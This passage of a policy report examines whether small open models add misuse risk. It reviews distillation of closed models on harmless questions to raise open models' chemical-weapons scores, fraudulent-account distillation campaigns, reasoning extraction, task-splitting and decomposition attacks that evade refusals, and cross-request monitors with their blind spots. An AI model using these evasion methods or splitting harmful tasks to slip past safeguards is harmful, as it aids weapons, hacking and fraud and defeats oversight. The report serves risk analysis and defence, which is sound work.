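Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether distillation could make an open model more dangerous using only questions that the closed model's safeguards would not block. They asked a closed model harmless questions from a field close to chemical weapons, fine-tuned open models on the answers, and tested the results on eight tasks about making and handling chemical weapons. The open models were versions that no longer refused requests. Before training, the researchers used another model to screen out material likely to be useful in weapons, so that any gain would come from harmless chemistry.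 They also kept the answers to similar lengths, because longer answers tend to score better even when they are no more useful.

The teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the top of the scale was the same model's score with its safeguards defeated. Of the four students, Llama 3.3 70B closed the largest share of the gap between it and that score, 38.8 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B closed the smallest, 24.7 percent.

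The control students, which trained on roughly as much material from textbooks or from their own answers, gained little or got worse. The other students' gains therefore seem to have come from the teacher's answers. But the textbooks only went up to undergraduate level, so they are a poor substitute for all the public material a determined person could find.

The 70-billion-parameter student's score rose with each successive release from Anthropic and OpenAI that the researchers tried as its teacher. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, the student recovered 71.1 percent, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Opus is now several generations old, and a current teacher would probably produce a better student.

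Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested how effective the safeguards had been. They trained one copy of the student on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards defeated, and another on a second set of harmless answers. The table shows the main results.

| Teacher | Training answers | Student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless | 8B | 24.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless | 70B | 38.8% |
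| Claude 4 Opus | Harmless | 70B | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, second set | 70B | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful | 70B | 50.9% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison. An attacker who could get only harmless answers gained about a third less than one who could get harmful ones, so the safeguards helped. But switching to a newer teacher made more difference than the safeguards. The student gained more from Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful ones.

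Stricter classifiers did little to stop the distillation. The researchers tried a demonstration system whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break them. It refused 99.92 percent of their original harmless questions, and even very basic questions about chemistry, so it would have been useless to an honest chemistry student. The researchers then found other harmless questions that it would answer. A student model trained on those answers recovered 49.0 percent of the gap, compared with 47.2 percent for one trained on answers from a similar model without the classifiers.

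### Do students copy ability or only style?

Earlier research gave a reason to doubt such gains. Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that students mostly copy their teacher's style. The researchers trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters were impressed at first because the students wrote confidently and organised their answers well. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students had closed little of the gap to ChatGPT. A student that had only learned to sound like a chemist might likewise lead graders to overestimate its knowledge of chemistry.

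To test whether students learned only style, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained copies of the 70-billion-parameter student on Claude's answers about other fields, which resembled the chemistry answers in length and layout. The results depended on the field, which they hardly would have if students learned only style. Training on the closest harmless field recovered 33.7 percent of the gap, biology 16.9 percent, and two sets of answers from a more distant branch of chemistry 11.2 and 7.4 percent.

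A drop that steep is good evidence that the student learned something about the subject. The distant fields still helped a little, and style could explain that help. If style explains all of it, style accounts for between about a fifth and a half of the 33.7 percent. Biology also helped more than the distant branch of chemistry, but with margins of error of around four points each, the order could be partly luck.

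The two studies can be reconciled. Gudibande and colleagues were mainly testing whether broad imitation data could turn a weak model into a good general assistant. They also found that a student could improve at a narrow task when its training data focused on that task, and a narrow improvement would satisfy most misusers.

### What limits a small student

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting with a better model helped more than training on more of the teacher's answers. The chemistry results are consistent with this, since the smallest student recovered the smallest share of its gap. But the four students came from three developers and differed in more than size, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 24.7 and 38.8 percent comes from the number of parameters.

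A small student might gain less because it has less knowledge to draw on. A model with 8 billion parameters has stored fewer facts about chemistry than one with 70 billion. Fine-tuning can teach a model to make better use of what it learned in pre-training, and Kaunismaa and colleagues call their method an "elicitation attack" for roughly this reason. The small student may also have less room for new material, or less ability to combine what it knows. These explanations are hard to separate with the available results.

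In their proxy-tuning study, Liu and colleagues gave the same training to a small and a large Llama 2 model. The small model kept up fairly well on trivia, which required recalling short facts, but fell far behind on maths problems, which required working through several steps. Dangerous laboratory or hacking tasks usually take many steps, so small models may fall behind on those too.

A small error rate at each step can also become a large one over a long procedure. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability $p^n$. With 20 steps, a model that is right 90 percent of the time at each step gets the whole procedure right 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step the figure is 36 percent, and at 98 percent it is 67 percent. Real steps aren't independent, and people can fix some mistakes. Even so, distillation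 could improve a small student model a great deal and still leave it too unreliable for someone who can't spot the errors.

All four student models in the chemistry experiment date from 2024. A newer small model may learn more from a teacher because it starts from a higher level. But it may also have less to gain, since its developer has probably already trained it on a larger model's answers. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with newer models to find out which effect is larger.

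A misuser doesn't necessarily need a closed model as the teacher. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed frontier, and someone who rents enough computing power to run one can collect its answers without an AI company monitoring them. A closed model then helps only to the extent that it can teach more than the best open one. For the same reason, releasing the weights of a strong large model could increase how much every small student can learn, while releasing another small model of average quality would add very little.

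### Distillation on an industrial scale

The largest known efforts to distil closed models have come from companies building competing ones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on IP addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's effort, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

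The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
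| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Companies do not use every exchange as a training example. According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work, although they also kept answers for training. Companies also used Claude to grade their models' answers and clean up training data. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A provider can hardly detect such purchases by watching SenseTime's accounts.

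In a joint cybersecurity advisory that month (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless in fact and law, and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That description is true but doesn't address the accusations, which are about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

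Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, many months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

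OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, the private working a model produces before it answers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, and has since fixed the flaw they exploited. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for this. The news site asked Moonshot for comment, but Johnson's article includes no reply.

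OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusations. Still, two companies and three government agencies have described similar behaviour, and Anthropic's reports give specific dates and volumes. There is better evidence for the scale of the activity than for its effect on the resulting models.

### How much the campaigns achieved, and for which models

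According to CNAS, the effect of distillation is hard to measure because an analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and each run at this scale could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The analyst would also need the Chinese developer's starting model and private data. CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as Chinese engineers' remarks about the industry's dependence on shortcuts. It adds that these companies would be making a remarkable mistake if they were putting in all this effort without benefiting from it.

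CNAS also cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, and CNAS claims that even a third of the Claude material would be larger by "orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large by those figures. DeepSeek's own share was under 1 percent of the exchanges, or perhaps 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 data.

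More importantly for this report, these campaigns mostly helped train large models. The government advisory names DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters each, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. These are too large to run on an ordinary workstation. Alibaba is a partial exception, because its Qwen family includes many small models. Anthropic reports that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't say which sizes.

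A closed model's abilities can still reach small models in two stages. A company distils the closed model into a large open one, and then that company or anyone else distils the large open model into a small one. The second stage needs no fraudulent accounts. A person who downloads the small model may benefit from the closed model's answers without having used the closed model, though anyone with the hardware could use the large open model instead.

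Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either, which would make these campaigns more relevant to misuse. The finding seems to conflict with the chemistry experiment, where the student learned little about the dangerous tasks from distant subjects. The most likely explanation is that the students learned different things. Millions of worked solutions to coding and reasoning problems may improve a student's general problem solving, which helps in other subjects too, whereas a modest set of biology answers mostly teaches biology. But Anthropic's report gives no scores or model sizes for this finding, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment would be.

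### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have started to hide their models' reasoning because it seems to be especially valuable for training other models. OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, presents preventing distillation as a safety measure as well as a commercial one. OpenAI trained two student models from the same starting model. One learned from a teacher model's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that ordinary customers see. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, the first student generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The result supports hiding the reasoning, but it only compares the two students with each other, so it doesn't show that a student learns little from summaries and answers.

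Other evidence suggests that the benefit of training on a teacher's reasoning depends on the task. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning from a teacher's output cut a student model's maths score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but didn't affect its coding. The chemistry student models learned from the ordinary answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't produce hidden reasoning.

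OpenAI has made its models' reasoning much harder to extract, at least with the attacks it tried. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI had six AI models attack its own systems, and their success rate at recovering reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. A low average success rate is less reassuring against an attacker who can search for the rare attempt that works. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an AI company tested more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning, nearly all of which failed, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

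Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder for customers to catch. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that people pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to find where an automated process went wrong. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but it is often the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. Someone who can't see it may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted the wrong files. An AI company could reduce this problem by showing the full reasoning to customers it has vetted.

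### Detection, identity checks and whom they stop

Providers find distillation campaigns mainly by their pattern. A single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, so providers look for signs such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of linked accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI bans thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks.

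These defences suit the large campaigns they were built for. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99 percent would still leave 1.5 million. Someone who wants to teach one small model a narrow subject needs far fewer than that, and fewer than the 150,000 in DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's first report. They don't need a network of fake accounts, can spread the questions over weeks, and would look to the provider like a keen student.

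Privacy guarantees can also make distillation harder to detect. Many businesses use closed models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which guarantees that it doesn't share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. CNAS points out that this may prevent the developer from noticing distillation, while each host sees only part of a campaign spread over several. Closer monitoring would catch more distillation, but hospitals and law firms chose these services partly because nobody reads their requests.

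Identity checks burden fewer people if a provider uses them selectively. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that don't provide it. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could reserve some scientific abilities for vetted customers. This would probably work better against a lone misuser than detecting high-volume use, and be much less drastic than refusing nearly all chemistry. But it would shut out some people with good reasons to ask, particularly students and independent researchers, and it wouldn't stop a misuser with a genuine identity, a plausible job and no record. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

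The security agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make them less useful for training. Researchers are working on more systematic versions of this. *Antidistillation Sampling* examines whether a closed model can produce answers that people can read and use but that don't improve a student trained on them. *The Distillation Game* combines the teacher with a small stand-in for the student while the teacher writes, so here the defender uses guided decoding. But it also found that the usual tests overstate how well such defences work, because students that adapted to a defence recovered substantially more mathematical ability than those tests had suggested.

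Altered answers carry a particular risk for honest customers. A chemist or programmer who is wrongly suspected and quietly given worse answers may act on them, whereas a customer who is wrongly blocked knows it and can complain. The provider would need to be very sure of its suspicions, or make only changes that affect training without making the answer wrong.

Safeguards on a closed model can at least drive distillers to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable because the model's safeguards had degraded the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If a provider protects only its newest model, distillers can therefore still train on a capable older one.

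Governments have mostly treated distillation as a contest between countries. A White House memorandum of April 2026 promised to help American companies defend themselves against it, and a House committee approved a bill that month to identify and punish foreign companies that do it. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that officials were threatening sanctions by July, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that technology could also solve the problem. Sanctions might deter a company that wants to sell its models abroad, but not someone distilling a small model at home. A provider could stop that person only by treating a modest number of harmless questions as suspicious.

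## Splitting a task between a closed model and a small open one

In task splitting, someone uses a closed model for the harmless parts of a task and a small open model for the parts the closed one would refuse. They use the closed model's answers directly, rather than training another model on them as in distillation. Both methods require only an ordinary account.

Suppose a harmful task has three parts. Parts A and B are difficult, but many people have legitimate reasons to ask about them. Part C is easy, but asking for it reveals the harmful purpose. The table uses invented probabilities of getting each part right and assumes the parts are independent.

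| | A | B | C | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model alone | 90% | 90% | Refuses | 0% |
| Small model alone | 20% | 20% | 90% | 4% |
| Closed model for A and B, small model for C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

No safeguard has failed here, because the developer wants the closed model to answer questions like A and B, and the user never sent it C. The pair would still succeed 73 percent of the time even if no jailbreak worked on the closed model.

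The gain depends on the difficulty and the harm being in different parts of the task. If C were as hard for the small model as A and B, the pair would succeed only 16 percent of the time. If A and B were easy, the small model could do the whole task alone. If A revealed the purpose, the closed model would refuse it.

### Adding flaws to sound code

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) tested task splitting on models current in spring 2024. In one experiment, the goal was to produce code with a deliberate security flaw, which someone might try to slip into a shared software project. The experiment used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, or 300 tasks. A Claude 3 model, one of three tested, wrote sound code, and an open model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code worked and contained the flaw.

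Jones and colleagues also tested each model alone, both with a single request and with the same steps the pair used. The second test checks whether the steps help even without another model. Alone, the Claude models refused nearly every time and never scored above 3.0 percent.

| Open model | Alone, one request | Alone, in steps | Best result with a Claude 3 model | Refusals in that pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
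| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 45.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 83.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.7% |

The first three models are small. Llama 2 13B scored lower than Llama 2 7B, at 4.0 percent against 11.0 percent, because it refused more often. Jones and colleagues used the models as their developers released them, and the 13B model refused to add the flaw 84 percent of the time. Of the tasks each model attempted, the 7B model succeeded on about 20 percent, the 13B model on about 25 percent and the 70B model on about 43 percent. These figures are rough, since the 13B model attempted only about 49 tasks and may have refused the worst ones, but they suggest that ability rose with size in this family. A misuser could cheaply remove the refusals, so the two smaller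 Llama models' scores probably understate what they could contribute.

Size predicts performance poorly across model families. Mistral 7B did at least as well as Llama 2 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. It also beat Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, and neither size nor refusals can explain that result. Mistral 7B's gain of 25 points over its own best score is the study's clearest evidence that a small model and a closed one can do much more together. Mixtral's gain of 6 points could be due to chance.

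The results on other tasks were mixed. Mistral 7B produced working scripts for three of 130 hacking tasks (2.3 percent) alone and for eight (6.2 percent) with its best partner. But Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest of the closed models, refused only a little over half of these requests when it worked in steps, and scored 10.8 percent alone. Someone with access to Haiku therefore gained nothing from Mistral 7B. In another test, the models wrote messages to turn a simulated Twitter user against a politician. Working in steps without a partner raised Mistral 7B's score from 47.3 to 68.0 percent, and help from Claude 3 Opus added less than 4 points.

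Using GPT-4 as the judge is an obvious weakness, especially as some of the researchers struggled to check the code themselves. GPT-4 could have favoured the pairs because it gave higher scores to Claude's tidy code. However, Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with explicit images, which they labelled by eye without knowing which system had made them. A small open image model combined with OpenAI's closed DALL-E 3 succeeded on 14 to 54 percent of the images across three sets, while neither model exceeded 12 percent alone.

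The tasks were also synthetic. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems and the flaws, and each problem fit in a single script. Real projects may not divide as neatly into a harmless part and an easy part.

### Questions chosen to need both models

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues made a harder test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of dangerous multiple-choice questions. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and two weaker open models usually got it wrong. About 1 percent met these conditions, leaving 50 questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

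The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, divided each biology question into parts, sent them to a closed model and used the replies to choose an answer. When it did all the work itself, it scored about 28 to 33 percent, not far above guessing. The table compares splitting the questions with asking the closed model directly and with the best of four jailbreak methods.

| Closed model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split with Qwen2.5-7B |
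|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The last column uses a version of Qwen with extra training in dividing questions. Without that training, the pair with GPT-5 scored 45.3 percent.

Splitting had its biggest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Together, the two models scored about 17 points higher than Qwen's best score alone, though 50 questions are too few for a precise figure. More computing time doesn't explain the gain, because splitting made answers worse on questions the closed model would answer directly.

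Even the individual parts of a task often looked suspicious. GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of them, so its refusals still limited what the two models could do together. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a later test of 253 AI agent tasks, uses three guard models to check that each part looks harmless by itself.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues threw out any question the weaker models could usually answer, so their test measures how much a closed model helps when a small one is stuck, not how often a misuser would be in that position. They also relied on agreement between models, rather than experts, to check the answers.

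Larger open models did well without help. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68 percent alone, so anyone who could run it had no reason to pair the 7B model with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent with or without GPT-5. The 7B model did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 82 percent, but jailbreaking Gemini worked even better. On the cybersecurity questions, splitting the task helped only modestly, partly because the closed models refused fewer of them.

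### Newer closed models

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents, which carry out many steps with software tools. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b acted as a supervisor and gave narrow engineering jobs to GPT-5.2 agents without revealing the overall goal. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, the supervisor scored zero alone and 36.7 to 40.0 percent with the agents. Each exercise has a hidden string of text to find, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

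This shows that a weaker model can direct a stronger one through a long task. But gpt-oss-120b has four times as many parameters as this report allows for a small model. The researchers also declared the exercises off limits only for the test, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have refused the whole job.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small open model with 14 billion parameters and its refusals removed divided each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and combined the answers. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8 percent of the questions outright and 19.2 percent in part, and the partial refusals often still contained something useful. Within two families of open models, larger answering models generally led to more useful results, according to a panel of four model judges, though some of the judges often disagreed with each other. The main comparison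 was between answering models, so it gives little evidence of how much the small model could have done alone.

Liao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect better answering models to matter. Let $R$ be the chance that the combined answers to $k$ questions are harmful, and $R^*$ the same chance for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. They prove that

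$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i}$$

where $\Delta_i$ measures how far the real model's answers to question $i$ differ from the ideal model's. As models improve, these differences shrink and $R$ has to approach $R^*$. If the training data contains the scattered pieces of something harmful, $R^*$ may be high. The formula says little about any particular model today, though. With five questions and a $\Delta$ of 0.4 for each, the right-hand side is already 1, and two probabilities can't differ by more than that. A 200-token answer reaches 0.4 with an average difference of only 0.002 per token.

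### Monitoring across requests

A closed model's provider can't see what the small model does, but it can look for a pattern in the questions it receives. Attackers already split up tasks. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers divided their work against about thirty targets into small, innocent-looking jobs for Claude. Anthropic discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

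Checking one request at a time works poorly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detectors by their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

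They then kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, and had a model judge the list as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. But when the monitor was set to catch 90 percent of attacks, only 13 to 19 percent of its flags were correct.

Attackers can use several accounts, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and sends only suspicious groups to a model for closer reading. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8 percent of attacks while refusing 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that refused the same share of harmless conversations caught 55 percent. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them daily. Misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation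 in a hundred, and the new monitor's advantage over the standard one shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

Questions from the same project can look unrelated, so similar wording isn't always a good way to link them. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry one day and motors the next. Liao and colleagues trained a small search model to find earlier questions that serve the same purpose. When this model supplied a classifier with five related questions instead of one, the classifier recognised 76.5 percent of harmful cases, up from 49.5 percent.

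Monitors may also detect misuse too late to prevent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that monitors could detect split tasks with an AUC of 0.95, but were poor at identifying when the harm began. For example, a warning that arrives after an agent has sent out stolen data would not prevent the theft.

The problem may be much harder when a provider can't tell which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies, and all of them missed attacks or blocked too many ordinary users.

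Better monitoring reduces privacy for honest customers, and it could also lock out someone with several unrelated interests because their questions happen to look alarming together.

### Does the person need the small model?

If the small model does only the easy part, many people could do that part themselves. In the code experiment, a competent programmer could add the flaw to Claude's sound code by hand. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mention a man who asked ChatGPT separate questions, including one about fireworks law, before an attack in Las Vegas in 2025. Their account doesn't mention a second model.

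Jones and colleagues accept that a person who can already produce the harmful result gains nothing from combining models. They argue that the combination still matters when someone wants to automate the work or can't do the task alone.

The stronger argument that small models help with misuse is that they can automate work. If adding a flaw by hand takes an hour, adding one to each of a thousand projects takes about six months of full-time work. A small model could do it in the background for little more than the cost of electricity, and a success rate of 50 percent would be good enough if failed attempts had no consequences. This argument applies to harms that grow with volume, such as flawed code and manipulative messages. Automation matters much less to someone who needs one correct plan for a weapon and has plenty of time.

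The benefit of a small model is less certain when the task is beyond the user's ability. A novice may be unable to do even the part that is easy for a small model, so the model could help. But the same novice would struggle to notice its mistakes. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a non-expert in this kind of test. If so, their results partly measure how much a closed model would help a person who had no open model.

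For automation, the small model only needs to be cheap to run, comply with harmful requests, and be capable enough to finish the job. Mistral 7B already met these requirements for flawed code in 2024. A new small model would add the most to misuse if it could do a harmful part of a task that older small models can't do and closed models refuse.

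## The argument that small models are low risk, premise by premise

Many people think developers should be free to release small models without special checks. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has five premises:

1. Severe misuse, such as making a weapon that could kill many people, takes a very capable model.
2. Small models are not that capable.
3. A model's size, or the computation used to train it, is a fair sign of its capability, so a regulator can recognise weak models without testing each one.
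4. A model can be judged on its own, by what people can do with it alone.
5. Stronger open-weight models are already public, so one more small model adds little.

Therefore developers may release small models without special scrutiny.

The first four premises are a complete argument that small models are too weak to be dangerous (absolute uplift). The fifth is a separate argument that even a dangerous small model would change little, because people already have better models (marginal uplift). Either argument would be enough to support the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both.

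Toh and Jain rely on the first premise. They sort AI systems into three tiers and want the lowest, meant for education, to be as open as possible. In their view, a "small or distilled" model offers most of the teaching value of a large one with a fraction of the potential for misuse.

### Does severe misuse need a capable model?

For weapons, the first premise is plausible and widely accepted. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of capability, following a declaration by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. AI companies have behaved as if they agree. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

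Other kinds of harm require much less capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are. Each case does little harm compared with a biological attack, but someone with a cheap model can carry out many of them.

Suppose a small model runs a scam that works once in 1,000 attempts and costs each victim $500. A million attempts would cost people $500,000. A frontier model might succeed ten times as often, but if its provider closes the account after 10,000 attempts, the total loss is $50,000. The small model does more damage because no provider can cut off access to it. So the first premise holds for harms that need one difficult success, but not for harms that build up through repetition.

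The second premise is true at any given moment but becomes outdated quickly. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), the research group Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models that fit on one high-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The open models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Some of these open models have 31 to 33 billion parameters, just over this report's limit for a small model.

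If that lag has held, then during 2026 small models caught up with the frontier models that first led companies to add safeguards against biological misuse. But Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Matching those frontier models on tests doesn't make a small model dangerous. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, mid-2025 frontier models gave novices no clear benefit.

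### What size and training compute show

Size is a useful guide to capability when models are about the same age and differ greatly in size. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others. It calls size an imperfect but reasonable proxy for capability, because much larger models are often more capable.

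Size is a poor guide to capability when comparing models released several years apart. The table shows results that Epoch AI collected on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | About 1,800 billion (estimate) | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 36% |
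| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 57.5% |
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B | March 2025 | 7.8 billion | 62.6% |

EXAONE Deep scored twice as high as GPT-4 with less than 0.5% of the parameters. It is a reasoning model, which suits it to this kind of test, and it probably knows far fewer facts than GPT-4. Even so, if a regulator had exempted models under 30 billion parameters in 2023 as too weak to worry about, the exemption would have covered much more capable models by 2025.

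The falling price of AI suggests the same thing. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

That figure measures the price of running a model, not its size or training compute. Roodman and Bye found that this price fell about six times as fast as the price of computing power, so cheaper chips can explain only part of the fall. Smaller and more efficient models presumably explain some of the rest. But Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on the article, points out that AI companies are losing money, so investors may be subsidising the low prices.

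The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32 percent a quarter. If model size and training compute follow a similar path, a threshold set to catch today's most worrying capability could go out of date fastest in its first year or two.

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's data include two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which is slightly too large to count as small here. Alibaba's version scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond. The version that DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62 percent, although that training increased total compute by well under 1 percent.

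A regulator could count a distilled model's compute in three ways. Take an invented student model with 8 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens from a teacher with a trillion parameters:

| What the regulator counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Also the computation the teacher used to write the answers | Almost unchanged |
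| Also the teacher's own training, assumed to be 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The second method barely changes the total, because a large model needs only about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to write 10 million tokens. The third raises the total about 140-fold.

None of these totals measures what the student learned. The first two make a distilled model look like any other small model. The third counts a student that learned one narrow subject the same as its teacher, and would cover many harmless hobby projects. It is also hard to apply when outsiders distil a closed model, because the developer may not have published the model's training compute.

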